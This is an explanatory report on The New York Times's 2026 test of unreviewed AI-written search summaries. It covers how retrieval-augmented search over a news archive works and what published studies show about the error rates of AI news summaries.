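# The New York Times's test of AI-generated search summaries

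## What did The New York Times test in August 2026?

In the summer of 2026 The New York Times began showing a small share of its visitors a new search page. It answered a query with links to Times articles and a few sentences on the subject that an AI system had written from the paper's own reporting. No Times journalist or editor read these summaries before readers did, which was new for the news side of the company. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, reported the test on 23 August for the news site Semafor.

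The Times is a daily newspaper in New York that dates from 1851. Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien* says the paper has built a thriving subscription business over the past decade. Its union unit, the Times Guild, has 1,500 members, mostly journalists. Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026) quotes a letter to management in which Guild members put the number of subscribers in the millions. In September 2026 unionized employees protested outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala, partly over AI, according to Katz's *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (2026).

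### The search box before the test

Site search is the search box on a publisher's own site or app, and unlike Google, it searches only that publisher's material. At the Times, it sits behind a magnifying-glass icon on the home page and covers articles from 1851 to today. According to the Times help-center page *New York Times Archived Articles and TimesMachine*, results come from headlines, the full text of articles, author names, dates and index terms, which are subject labels. The page's search tips are to choose specific terms, put exact phrases in quotation marks, and then narrow the list by date, section or type of article. The search returns a list of articles, which users then have to read themselves.

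Articles published after 1980 are available in full text, but some earlier ones appear only as an excerpt with a link to TimesMachine, a subscriber-only digital replica of the printed issues from 1851 to 2002.

Some users thought the tool worked badly. *New York Times search enshittification* (Hirsch, 2026), posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on 4 July, described a search for "McGeorge Bundy", the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, that returned two relevant results and then dozens of articles about the World Cup. Hirsch, a paying subscriber, also complained that the date picker now moved one month at a time, so reaching an old article could take hundreds of clicks.

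That is only one subscriber's query, but it fits what several Times employees told Semafor's Tani. They described the new feature as a necessary step because the paper's search tools had long lagged behind its other publishing products. Tani did not give these employees' names or jobs, and other journalists in the newsroom were skeptical of the summaries.

The employees' argument supports improving the search results more than it supports adding AI summaries. Hirsch's problem was with which articles the tool found and the order in which it listed them. Better matching would fix that without generated text, and a summary of the World Cup articles would not have helped someone looking for Bundy. A poor search tool is a good reason to rebuild search, but whether the new version should also write summaries is a separate decision. Public comments on the test mostly treat the two as one.

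### What the new page returned

A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes new text in response to a prompt, which is the instructions and material someone gives it. An AI summary is a language model's short version of one or more articles.

Visitors in the test got excerpts from Times stories, relevant links and several-sentence AI summaries of Times reporting. In a made-up example (Tani did not print a summary from the test), a search for Bundy might have shown a line from a 1965 article, links to a few more articles, and four sentences on what the Times has reported about Bundy and the Vietnam War. Although the excerpt and the summary can look alike on a screen, a Times journalist wrote the excerpt, while AI generated the summary and nobody at the Times had read it before it appeared.

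The summaries drew only on the Times's own journalism. The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* contrasts the tool, which does not search the open web, with a chatbot that answers questions about the world. The restriction keeps out errors and inventions from other sources, but a model can still misstate accurate reporting.

Graham James, a Times spokesperson, told Semafor that the paper is always testing new ways for people to find and engage with its journalism, and that this "experimental feature" was an example of "using the latest technology to create a better search experience". His quoted remarks did not address accuracy or the absence of an editor, the two things that bothered people in the newsroom.

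Human review here means that a journalist or editor reads a text before readers see it. A newsroom can do this for a summary at the top of an article, because there is only one text and it can wait for an editor. A search page has to respond to whatever a visitor types, and the visitor expects an answer in seconds, so an editor has almost no chance to read it first. The Guild has asked for contract language requiring human oversight of AI, and Tani judged that such a clause would make the search tool impractical. Editors could still test the system before launch or read samples of its output afterwards, but neither would count as human review of the text that a given reader sees. Tani did not report whether the Times does either.

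### Which "first" it was

Semafor reported two firsts, only one of which holds up without qualification. It called the search page the paper's first generative AI tool for readers, meaning one that uses AI to produce new text, images or sound. It also made a narrower claim, that the company's news side had never before tested AI-written text without a journalist or editor reviewing it before it reached readers.

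Wirecutter, the company's product-review site, poses a problem for the broad version. The site recommends some of the products it tests and may earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys one, as The New York Times' *Wirecutter Product Recommendations* explains. According to Tani's own article, Wirecutter had recently begun testing Wirecutter Finder, an AI search feature that points users to AI-generated summaries and tips drawn from the site's recommendations.

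Digiday's *How Wirecutter is switching up its content and audience strategy*, which was online by early July 2026, gives a fuller account of what seems to be the same feature. Leilani Han, Wirecutter's director of commerce, told an industry conference that the site's search had previously matched keywords but now worked more like a "product finder", summarizing Wirecutter's reporting on a topic and helping point readers to the product they wanted. Han said the change had "definitely" increased clicks through to product recommendations, but declined to give a figure.

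So the company had already shown AI summaries to the public when Semafor wrote about the news search page. The broad claim is true only if "The New York Times" means the newspaper and excludes its sister site, Wirecutter. Wirecutter also had an obvious way to tell whether its tool was working, since clicks on recommendations can earn commissions. James named no comparable measure for the news search page.

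The narrower claim also needs its qualifier about journalists and editors, because language models had helped to produce text for Times readers before. IRE's *Inside the New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025), an article by a member of the paper's AI team for the association Investigative Reporters and Editors, describes an internal tool called Echo. Echo first drafted summaries, which editors edit before publication. Staff later used it to pull key quotes out of articles, suggest story tags and help write news quizzes, sometimes across hundreds of articles at once. With Echo, a person decides what text reaches readers, but no one did this for the search page.

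In August, the news operation for the first time showed readers AI-written text that nobody in the newsroom had checked. The paper had used AI before, and the company had already shown the public AI summaries on Wirecutter. But the newsroom had reason to care about this step, because the search page summarizes the paper's news reporting, while Wirecutter's summaries cover products such as air purifiers.

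### How the test became public

In July 2026, before readers heard about the test, management told the Guild during a contract bargaining session that it would test AI summaries in search. Breaker, a media newsletter by Lachlan Cartwright, reported this on 7 August, according to The Next Web. In Breaker's *Tucker's Sports Bet, NYT A.I. Fight, Axel's Telegraph Coronation*, Cartwright described a heated discussion in which the Guild accused the Times of contradicting its own AI standards, and added that this "may not be the case".

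On Sunday 23 August, Tani reported in Semafor that the Times had "quietly rolled out" the feature in recent weeks. The Times has given no start date, but management was still describing the test as a future plan in July, so the page probably went live in late July or the first half of August. Hirsch's complaint about the World Cup articles came earlier, on 4 July, and nothing connects the problem described in that post with the new page.

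### What the Times has not disclosed

In August the Times had not said which language model wrote the summaries, how many people were seeing them or how long the test would run. The Next Web lists these as unknown, along with whether the summaries carry a label, what happens when one is wrong, and whether the feature would go beyond the test group. The only available measure of the test's size is "a small subset of visitors," which on a site with millions of subscribers could mean a few thousand people or many more. Tani also did not specify whether the visitors were subscribers or how much of the archive the summaries could draw on.

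Abu-Fadel (2026), in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*, is more cautious about the labels than The Next Web, writing that Semafor's report does not specify how the summaries are labeled or how the paper handles errors. By that account, the page may well have had a clear label that Tani did not mention. Anyone in the test group could have seen whether it did. How the paper handles errors is harder to observe from outside, because it depends on whether someone there collects complaints and what that person can change.

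Almost everything public about how the page worked comes from Tani's article. The Next Web's piece and Abu-Fadel's both rework that article, so they don't independently confirm it. The Media Copilot, which published Abu-Fadel's piece, drafts such posts with AI before human editors revise them. The strongest evidence that the test existed is the statement from James, the company's spokesperson, who described the feature and called it experimental.

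### From September to December

As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported that the Times expanded, changed or ended the test. Companies often start and stop small trials of web features without an announcement, so the lack of reports is about as consistent with a test that is still running as with one that stopped in September.

The Times made news in November with a different AI tool that also searches its archive, and the two are easy to confuse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, describes News Agent, an internal interface that the paper launched in late July, around the time the reader test began. Journalists use it to search the archive, check copy against the stylebook, draft requests for government records and work through large collections of documents. It grew out of a system for the Justice Department's files on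 Jeffrey Epstein. More than 100 Times journalists asked that system about 4,500 questions between 9 February and mid-June, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories.

News Agent does not write articles, and readers have no access to it. The paper instructs its reporters to treat the output as fallible and to verify findings against the original documents. Many of the leads from the Epstein system failed that check. Reporters see News Agent's mistakes first and are expected to look for them, while mistakes on the search page go straight to readers, who would have to open the articles to notice them.

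## How can a search page write a summary from a newspaper's archive?

The Times has not published the design of its search page. The standard method for building such tools would produce a page like the one Tani described, though the Times's version may differ at any step.

A search page can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first finds relevant passages and then has a language model write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, fetched a handful for each question and gave them to a language model with the question. An engineer can update such a system's answers by replacing the collection of passages, whereas a model that relies only on what it learned in training has to be trained again.

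Lewis and colleagues tested this on 82 world leadership positions whose holder changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The answers depended on the collection's year, but a newspaper's archive mixes articles from 2016 and 2018 with everything else since 1851, which causes much of the difficulty in searching it.

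### Splitting and indexing the articles

Before anyone searches, the system splits each article into passages, because a long article covers many topics and the model needs only the part relevant to the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer, which built an archive assistant for its reporters, uses passages of about 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), or roughly 400 words. Neighboring passages overlap by about 20%, according to Chivers (2025), in *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*, so a sentence near a cut usually appears whole in at least one of them. The system also stores labels such as date and author, which it can use to filter searches.

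The system then builds two indexes. The first, a keyword index, records which passages contain each word. A formula, usually BM25, scores a passage higher the more often the query's words appear in it, giving extra weight to rare words and adjusting for length. This works well for names like "McGeorge Bundy" but badly when the reader and the reporter chose different words, such as "layoffs" and "job cuts".

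The other index holds embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A separate AI model computes one for every passage in advance and one for the query when it arrives. The system then compares them by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

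Here q · p is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

Neither index is better for everything. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, ran 23,088 questions against 7,318 financial documents. Keyword search put the right document in the top five for 64% of questions and embeddings for 59%. Merging the two rankings raised this to 70%. Keyword search suits financial documents because they are full of company names and exact terms. News is also full of names, so a newspaper would probably want both indexes. The major search engines have merging built in, as *PILLAR* (2026) notes, although many simple systems still use embeddings alone.

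### A worked example

Suppose a reader of an invented city's newspaper asks, "How much is the harbor tunnel toll?" The archive has three passages on the subject:

- A is a news story from four weeks ago. Drivers now pay $9 for the crossing under the harbor. The words "tunnel toll" do not appear.
- B is a news story from 2019 that gives the harbor tunnel toll as $6 and uses the phrase several times.
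- C is an opinion column that calls the tunnel toll an unfair tax on night-shift workers.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough here. Let the query be (0.8, 0.6), A (0.6, 0.8), B (1, 0) and C (0, 1). All four have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The similarity of A to the query is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For B it is 0.80 and for C 0.60. Ranking by meaning correctly puts A, the new story, first. The keyword index ranks the passages B, C, A, because A shares so few words with the question.

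The system now has to merge the two rankings. It can't simply add the scores, because BM25 scores have no upper limit while cosine similarity never exceeds 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this mismatch as the main reason for merging ranks instead. The usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher's *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (2009). It scores each passage by summing 1/(60 + rank) over the rankings.

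| Passage | Cosine similarity | Rank by meaning | Rank by keyword | Fused score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (new story, $9) | 0.96 | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| B (2019 story, $6) | 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| C (opinion column) | 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 |

B ranks above A, so the outdated price leads the list. Each story is first in one ranking, but B is second in the other, while A is third. A's clear lead in similarity has no effect, since fusion would give the same result if A had led by 0.001. Changing the constant k would not change the order either, because 1/(k + 2) is larger than 1/(k + 3) for any positive k. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot experiment and found that the choice "was not critical".

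Some search engines instead rescale each set of scores so that its best passage gets 1 and its worst gets 0, then merge the sets. With equal weights, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.78, so the old story still ranks above A. A ranks above B only when the embedding scores get more than about 69% of the weight.

I made these numbers small and convenient, but the effect is common.

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, compared merged rankings with the two single rankings they combine on seven test collections, none of them news. On average, merging beat embeddings alone in every collection. But on 13% to 48% of queries, even the best merging method placed relevant documents lower than the better single ranking did. A newspaper that looks only at the average would choose to merge, and some of its readers would get worse results than a single ranking would have given them.

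Many systems add a reranker, a model that takes the query and one passage together and scores how well they match. Scoring a whole archive this way would be too slow, so the system reranks only the top few dozen candidates. In the financial test by Akarsu and colleagues, reranking the top 50 raised the share of questions with the right document in the top five from 70% to 82%. A reranker might move A up the ranking, because A answers the question. But B also looks like an answer, and only the dates show which price is current.

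### Writing the summary, or declining to

The system puts the top passages, often five or ten, into a prompt along with the query and some instructions. One research prompt, printed in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), requires the model to base its answer "solely on the retrieved evidence documents" and to put a document's number at the end of each sentence that document supports. A web page can turn those numbers into links to the articles the model cited, but readers still have to open an article to check whether it supports the sentence.

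A model told to use only the retrieved passages still retains what it learned in training. The 2020 system answered 11.8% of one set of questions correctly even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A reader who followed the links would not have found those answers. Later models get explicit instructions, which the 2020 system did not, and this should help. Still, Tani's phrase "based solely on the Times' own work" is a more reliable description of the model's input than of its output.

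Some questions have no answer in the archive, but retrieval still ranks some passage first. If the toll archive held only the opinion column, the column would top both rankings. Its fused score would be 2/61, about 0.033, the same as for an excellent passage that topped both, so the score cannot show that the answer is missing. The system needs another check, such as a minimum similarity or a model that judges whether the passages answer the question. The prompt must also allow the model writing the summary to decline.

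Langsner, describing in *The Washington Post* how that paper's reader chatbot was built, writes that the hard step was teaching the model to indicate when the paper had not covered something well enough. A search page can handle this more easily than a chatbot by leaving off the summary and showing only the links, as site search did before.

### Why a news archive is a difficult source

The 2019 toll story was accurate when it ran, and nobody revises it when the price changes. Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) write in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* that the passage nearest to a question "can be a true sentence about another year". Rerankers do not reliably fix this. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about current facts, each with one correct Wikipedia passage and 50 wrong ones. Of the wrong passages that a reranker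 placed above the correct one, between 84% and 98% were out of date. Some of that share comes from the test's design, because the researchers deliberately included old versions, but every passage carried its date and the rerankers still often ranked an older, more detailed text higher.

Splitting articles makes the problem worse, because news stories rely on their publication date. "The toll rises on Monday" means little once it is separated from the date at the top of the page. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes a program that writes the missing dates back into articles before indexing. This improved searches limited to a particular time, especially keyword searches. When the Inquirer's assistant had trouble with time, the paper used a simpler fix and supplied the current date along with the question.

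Corrections are a separate problem, because a corrected article was wrong when it was published. The Times appends corrections to its articles, but splitting an article into passages can separate a note at the bottom from an error in the third paragraph, and the search may then return the error without the note. If editors also fix the sentence, the error stays in the index until the system processes the article again.

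If an archived article is missing its correction note, a model is unlikely to supply the correction from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted scientific papers. In more than 80% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted. Newspaper corrections get far less attention than those retractions did, so a model would probably do worse with them.

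Opinion pieces lose their context in much the same way. On the page, readers can see from the label and the columnist's name that "the toll is an unfair tax" is an argument. In a 400-word passage, nothing may mark it as opinion, and a summary could repeat the claim as the paper's reporting. The remedy is to store the section label with each passage and either exclude opinion or require the summary to name the columnist. This is easy for recent articles with good labels and harder for scanned ones.

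Partial coverage of a subject can lead to worse summaries than no coverage. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that models given only outdated passages often gave confident wrong answers, while models given nothing useful were more likely to admit uncertainty. A newspaper that covered a subject closely until 2015 and then dropped it would supply the same kind of outdated passages.

### Date weighting

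The simplest defense against old facts is to give newer passages a bonus. One formula, from *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025), is:

score = 0.7 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The bonus starts at 0.3 and halves every 14 days. In the toll example, A is 28 days old and scores 0.672 + 0.075 = 0.747. B is years old, so its bonus is almost zero and it scores 0.560. If the system reorders the merged list by this score, the $9 story moves to the top.

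The same formula works poorly when the reader wants something old. A decades-old passage with a similarity of 0.96 scores 0.672, while a passage published today with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.720. Too strong a date bonus could explain the World Cup articles in Hirsch's search for Bundy, but this is a guess because The Times has not explained that search. The 14-day setting also does little to rank older articles by date. After five months the bonus is below 0.0003, so a story from 2023 has practically no advantage over one from 2019.

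Experiments show the same trade-off. In the search engine that Ouyang and colleagues built, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current, relevant one for 87%. Ranking older documents lower cut the outdated share to 50% but also cut the relevant share to 70%. In tests by An and colleagues, which scored how high the right passages ranked on a 100-point scale, adding a date score raised the result from 62 to 78 for facts that change and lowered it from 61 to 40 for facts that don't.

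It makes more sense to choose the date range for each question. "Who is the national security adviser?" needs the newest article, "Who was the national security adviser in 1965?" needs one from around 1965, and "What does a national security adviser do?" needs no particular date. Agarwal and colleagues built a system that sorts questions into these types. If a question includes a year, the system looks for passages within a year of it and, if it finds none, widens the window to as much as four years either way. On 193 previously unseen questions about people and organizations, the system got 76% exactly right, against 68% for a fixed two-year window. On 500 questions from another collection, the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers also traced most of the gains to other parts of the system, so the evidence for flexible windows is still weak.

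An and colleagues got better results by rewording the instructions to the reranker. One version scored 78 on facts that change over time and 61 on facts that don't, giving the full benefit of the date score without the loss. This looks like the more promising approach for a newspaper whose readers search for both this morning's news and the Johnson administration, although the test used Wikipedia, not news.

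### Correction flags

A correction flag marks a passage as wrong or replaced. The system can then drop the passage, substitute the corrected text or put the correction beside it in the prompt. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares retiring old statements this way, when a newer statement about the same thing replaces them, with sorting by date. It notes that sorting by date can make the results less relevant, and that a model told to prefer recent statements can still pick the wrong one.

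Corrections are much easier to flag than outdated facts. A correction is already a written note attached to a particular article, so a program only has to copy it onto the passages it affects. Nobody adds a note to the 2019 toll story when the price goes up. A person or a model would have to identify that the new article makes one sentence in the old one outdated but not the rest, and do that for every changing fact in an archive that goes back to 1851. A paper could sensibly flag all its corrections and rely on date weighting and the model to handle outdated facts.

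That judgment depends heavily on labels. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) swapped the dates on correct and outdated documents without changing the text, and accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. Swapping the names of reliable and unreliable websites lowered it by 24 points. In a newspaper's own archive, every passage comes from the same publisher, so the model can't use the site name to tell good evidence from bad. It has to rely on the date, the section and the correction flag instead, and a mistake in any of them directly affects its choice of evidence.

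### Systems that search more than once

Early systems ran one search per question. Newer ones let the model look at the results and search again, as *ITER* (2026) describes. On the toll question, a model that finds the 2019 price could then search for "harbor crossing price increase" and find the new story.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) showed that repeated searching can work well with keyword search alone. Its system gives the model tools to search, browse further down the results and open a document. On 830 difficult research questions, it reached 83.1% accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, higher than the published embedding-based systems in the comparison. Part of the gain came from better keyword settings and deeper result lists, not just from repeated searching. Still, a model that can rephrase its own query has less need for an index that matches "layoffs"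 to "job cuts".

More searching does not settle which of two conflicting articles to believe. Hu and colleagues examined how two leading models that could search the web repeatedly failed on questions about fast-changing facts. Most often, the model had found the information it needed but was misled by something else it had found. In a controlled test on a smaller model, outdated documents alone lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Adding documents on a similar subject that did not fit the question, many of them newer, lowered it to 56%. In the toll example, such a document would be a story from last week about the toll for a different tunnel, which date weighting would push up the list.

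Repeated searching also takes time and money. Hsu and colleagues allowed up to five minutes per question, and the GPT-5.5 run cost about $292, or 35 cents a question. The cheapest model they tried cost about 3.5 cents a question and got 68% right. A search page has only seconds to respond, so it can run one search or perhaps a few quick ones.

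## How often are such summaries wrong, and what can catch the errors?

The Times has not published an error rate for its search summaries, and Tani gave no example of a wrong one. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other AI tools, which differ in what they count as an error. There are four kinds of failure to keep apart. With the invented harbor tunnel from earlier, they would look like this:

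| Failure | Summary | Articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported statement | The toll pays for tunnel repairs. | No article mentions what the toll pays for. |
| Misread source | The toll rose by $9. | The toll rose to $9. |
| Omitted context | The toll is $9. | The toll is $9, but local residents pay half. |
| Faithful summary of an outdated article | The toll is $6. | A 2019 article gives $6 and a newer one gives $9. |

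Comparing a summary with its source articles exposes unsupported statements and misreadings. It doesn't catch an outdated price that matches the 2019 article it came from. Omissions are harder to judge. The comparison reveals them, but a short summary leaves out nearly everything, so someone has to decide which omissions mislead.

All four failures occurred when the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on news questions in 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a Perplexity answer about a strike in Birmingham whose quotes from a union and the city council appear in none of the articles it cited. Gemini said American tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented them as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. When asked whether Elon Musk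 had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment without mentioning that it was satire. Copilot's answer about bird flu said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

### Assistants that search the whole web

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers and missing context affected 14%.

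Much of the 45% is due to Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Rates of significant accuracy problems were similar for all four, at 18% to 22%. For a page that draws on a single newspaper, the accuracy figure is more useful than the 45%. It still depends on the judgment of raters who worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU used the results to argue that publishers need more control over such use. The examples above are mistakes by any standard, but raters could disagree about which problems are "significant".

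The BBC had run a smaller version of the study on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Nobody appears to have repeated the study in 2026, so the latest figures describe the assistants of mid-2025.

The other much-quoted result from 2025 measures citation rather than summarizing. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace to the original within its first three results, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, a dismal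 score, as Fortune (2025) reported. A newspaper's own search page would be unlikely to make these errors, because it has the headline, date and address of every article on file.

Newer systems do much better on simple facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. Four got more than 90% right. In a one-day retest without the answer options, scores fell by 16% to 17% on average. Each question tested one fact, while the EBU's journalists judged whole answers, so comparing the two studies does not show how much assistants have improved.

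A test from August 2026 bears more directly on search pages. The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, wrote 30 questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Speed may partly explain the gap, because a chatbot has more time to search again and check. The Times's page is more like those search summaries than like a chatbot, since it also offers a few sentences alongside a list of links.

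### Why these figures do not carry over to a single archive

Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the errors to retrieval, where the chatbot found the wrong page or nothing useful. When it found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. On the open web, paywalls, blocked crawlers and weaker sites on the same subject can make that source hard to find. Chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The Times's tool avoids these problems because it searches only articles the company has on file.

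A tool limited to a newspaper's archive may also rely on outdated articles. In late May 2025, three answers in the EBU study named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and one of them included the date of his death. A newspaper's archive holds years of articles that call Francis the pope, and a tool limited to that archive cannot check them against other sources.

Site searches also differ from the EBU's questions, which were full sentences with a definite subject. Someone who types "McGeorge Bundy" hasn't asked a specific question, so a summary could be right in every sentence and still leave out what the reader wanted. The Times's error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in the web studies.

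### Summaries of a supplied article

Some tests give the model an article to summarize, so they don't measure retrieval. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used the AI features in three web browsers to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model then split each summary into sentences and compared every sentence with the article.

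| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Not verifiable from the article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

A statement labeled "not verifiable" can still be true. When the researchers examined 90 of the summaries closely, they found little outright invention. Most of the problems were loose rewording or extra background. True background does no harm in a browser, but on a page that presents its text as a summary of Times reporting, it is still unsupported because the source articles do not contain it.

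Those 90 summaries had 880 sentences, or almost ten each. A 2.5% contradiction rate therefore means about one contradicted sentence for every four summaries. On the same articles, Chrome produced twice as many sentences without full support as Edge did, so a publisher's choice of model and instructions matters a good deal.

This is the closest match to the Times's tool among recent studies, but it probably misses some of the errors that tool would make. A browser starts with the right article, while a search page has to find the articles and then combine several of them. The measure also ignores omissions, so a summary that left out the article's main point would score 100% if its sentences were accurate.

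Xia and colleagues also found that the summaries were calmer than the articles. Summaries were less angry than the original for 56% of the articles that expressed anger, and more neutral for about 31% of the ideologically slanted ones. The researchers mostly treat this as a benefit, but it could be a fault when the article is an opinion column, because a columnist's argument reads like reporting when it is put in neutral language.

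### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose that a summary makes five statements, that each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that errors occur independently. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the Times. The chance that all five statements are right is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so 4.9% of summaries, or about 4,900 in 100,000, would contain at least one error.

In practice, errors probably cluster, because one outdated article can make every sentence that relies on it wrong. Fewer summaries would then contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them. If errors always came five at a time, only 1,000 of the 100,000 summaries would contain any. However the errors are distributed, a 1% error rate per statement means that between 1% and 5% of summaries contain at least one. If the rate were instead 2.5%, the contradiction rate in the browser study, and errors were independent,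 about 12% of summaries would contain at least one.

Longer texts are more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, a script of 50 statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

In December 2025 The Washington Post released personalized podcasts in its app, with AI-written scripts based on its articles. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours, people at the paper had found invented and misattributed quotes, and passages that presented a source's view as the paper's own. The paper's head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us".

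The company knew about the problem before release. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, described an internal review of three rounds of tests, in which between 68% and 84% of scripts failed to meet the paper's standards. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures overstate the number of serious errors. But the review also concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the tool, with a label describing it as a work in progress.

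The app advised listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). Few people will do that while listening on the way to work. A Post spokesperson defended the release, saying that digital products normally start in beta and launch fully only if they succeed with customers.

The Post's failure rate is a poor guide to the Times's, because a search summary is much shorter than a podcast script and does not have to imitate a conversation between hosts. The Post's decision to release its podcast after its tests had found the errors is more instructive, because it shows that testing protects readers only if a bad result can stop the launch.

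### The union chair's claim

Jim Luttrell, a senior staff editor who chairs the Times Guild, told Tani, "Every time AI summaries have been deployed, they have made embarrassing mistakes."

Luttrell is almost certainly right about mistakes. A tool that writes thousands of summaries will get some of them wrong, even at the low error rates in the illustration. It is much less clear that every deployment has also embarrassed its publisher. The Post's podcasts did, and Tani wrote that its chatbot for readers, Ask The Post AI, "can make basic errors". In the same article, Tani mentioned that The Wall Street Journal has used AI to summarize its stories, but he reported no embarrassment from that or from Wirecutter's AI search.

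Other cases provide little evidence of how often AI summaries are wrong. Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories by December 2025, one of which included a minor correction, but human editors oversaw them. The New Yorker uses AI voices to read out articles that people wrote.

The lack of a scandal does not show that a tool is accurate, because news coverage focuses on mistakes rather than correct summaries. For the same reason, the known cases overrepresent failures, so they do not support the claim "every time". A weaker claim, that any large deployment will produce mistakes, some of them embarrassing, is well founded and is enough to support Luttrell's argument for safeguards.

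### Checks short of reading every summary

A second model can check each sentence of a summary against the source passages before the summary appears, but such checkers vary in accuracy. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labeled 492 summary sentences without seeing the models' results. The most accurate checker, a fairly small model, gave results that differed from the person's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. For the least accurate, the figure was as high as 29%.

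Commercial models were better at catching unsupported claims in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator judged unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. The models wrongly flagged only three to five of the 55 supported claims. But another annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged. Part of the disagreement is about how loosely a claim can paraphrase its source, which better software will not settle.

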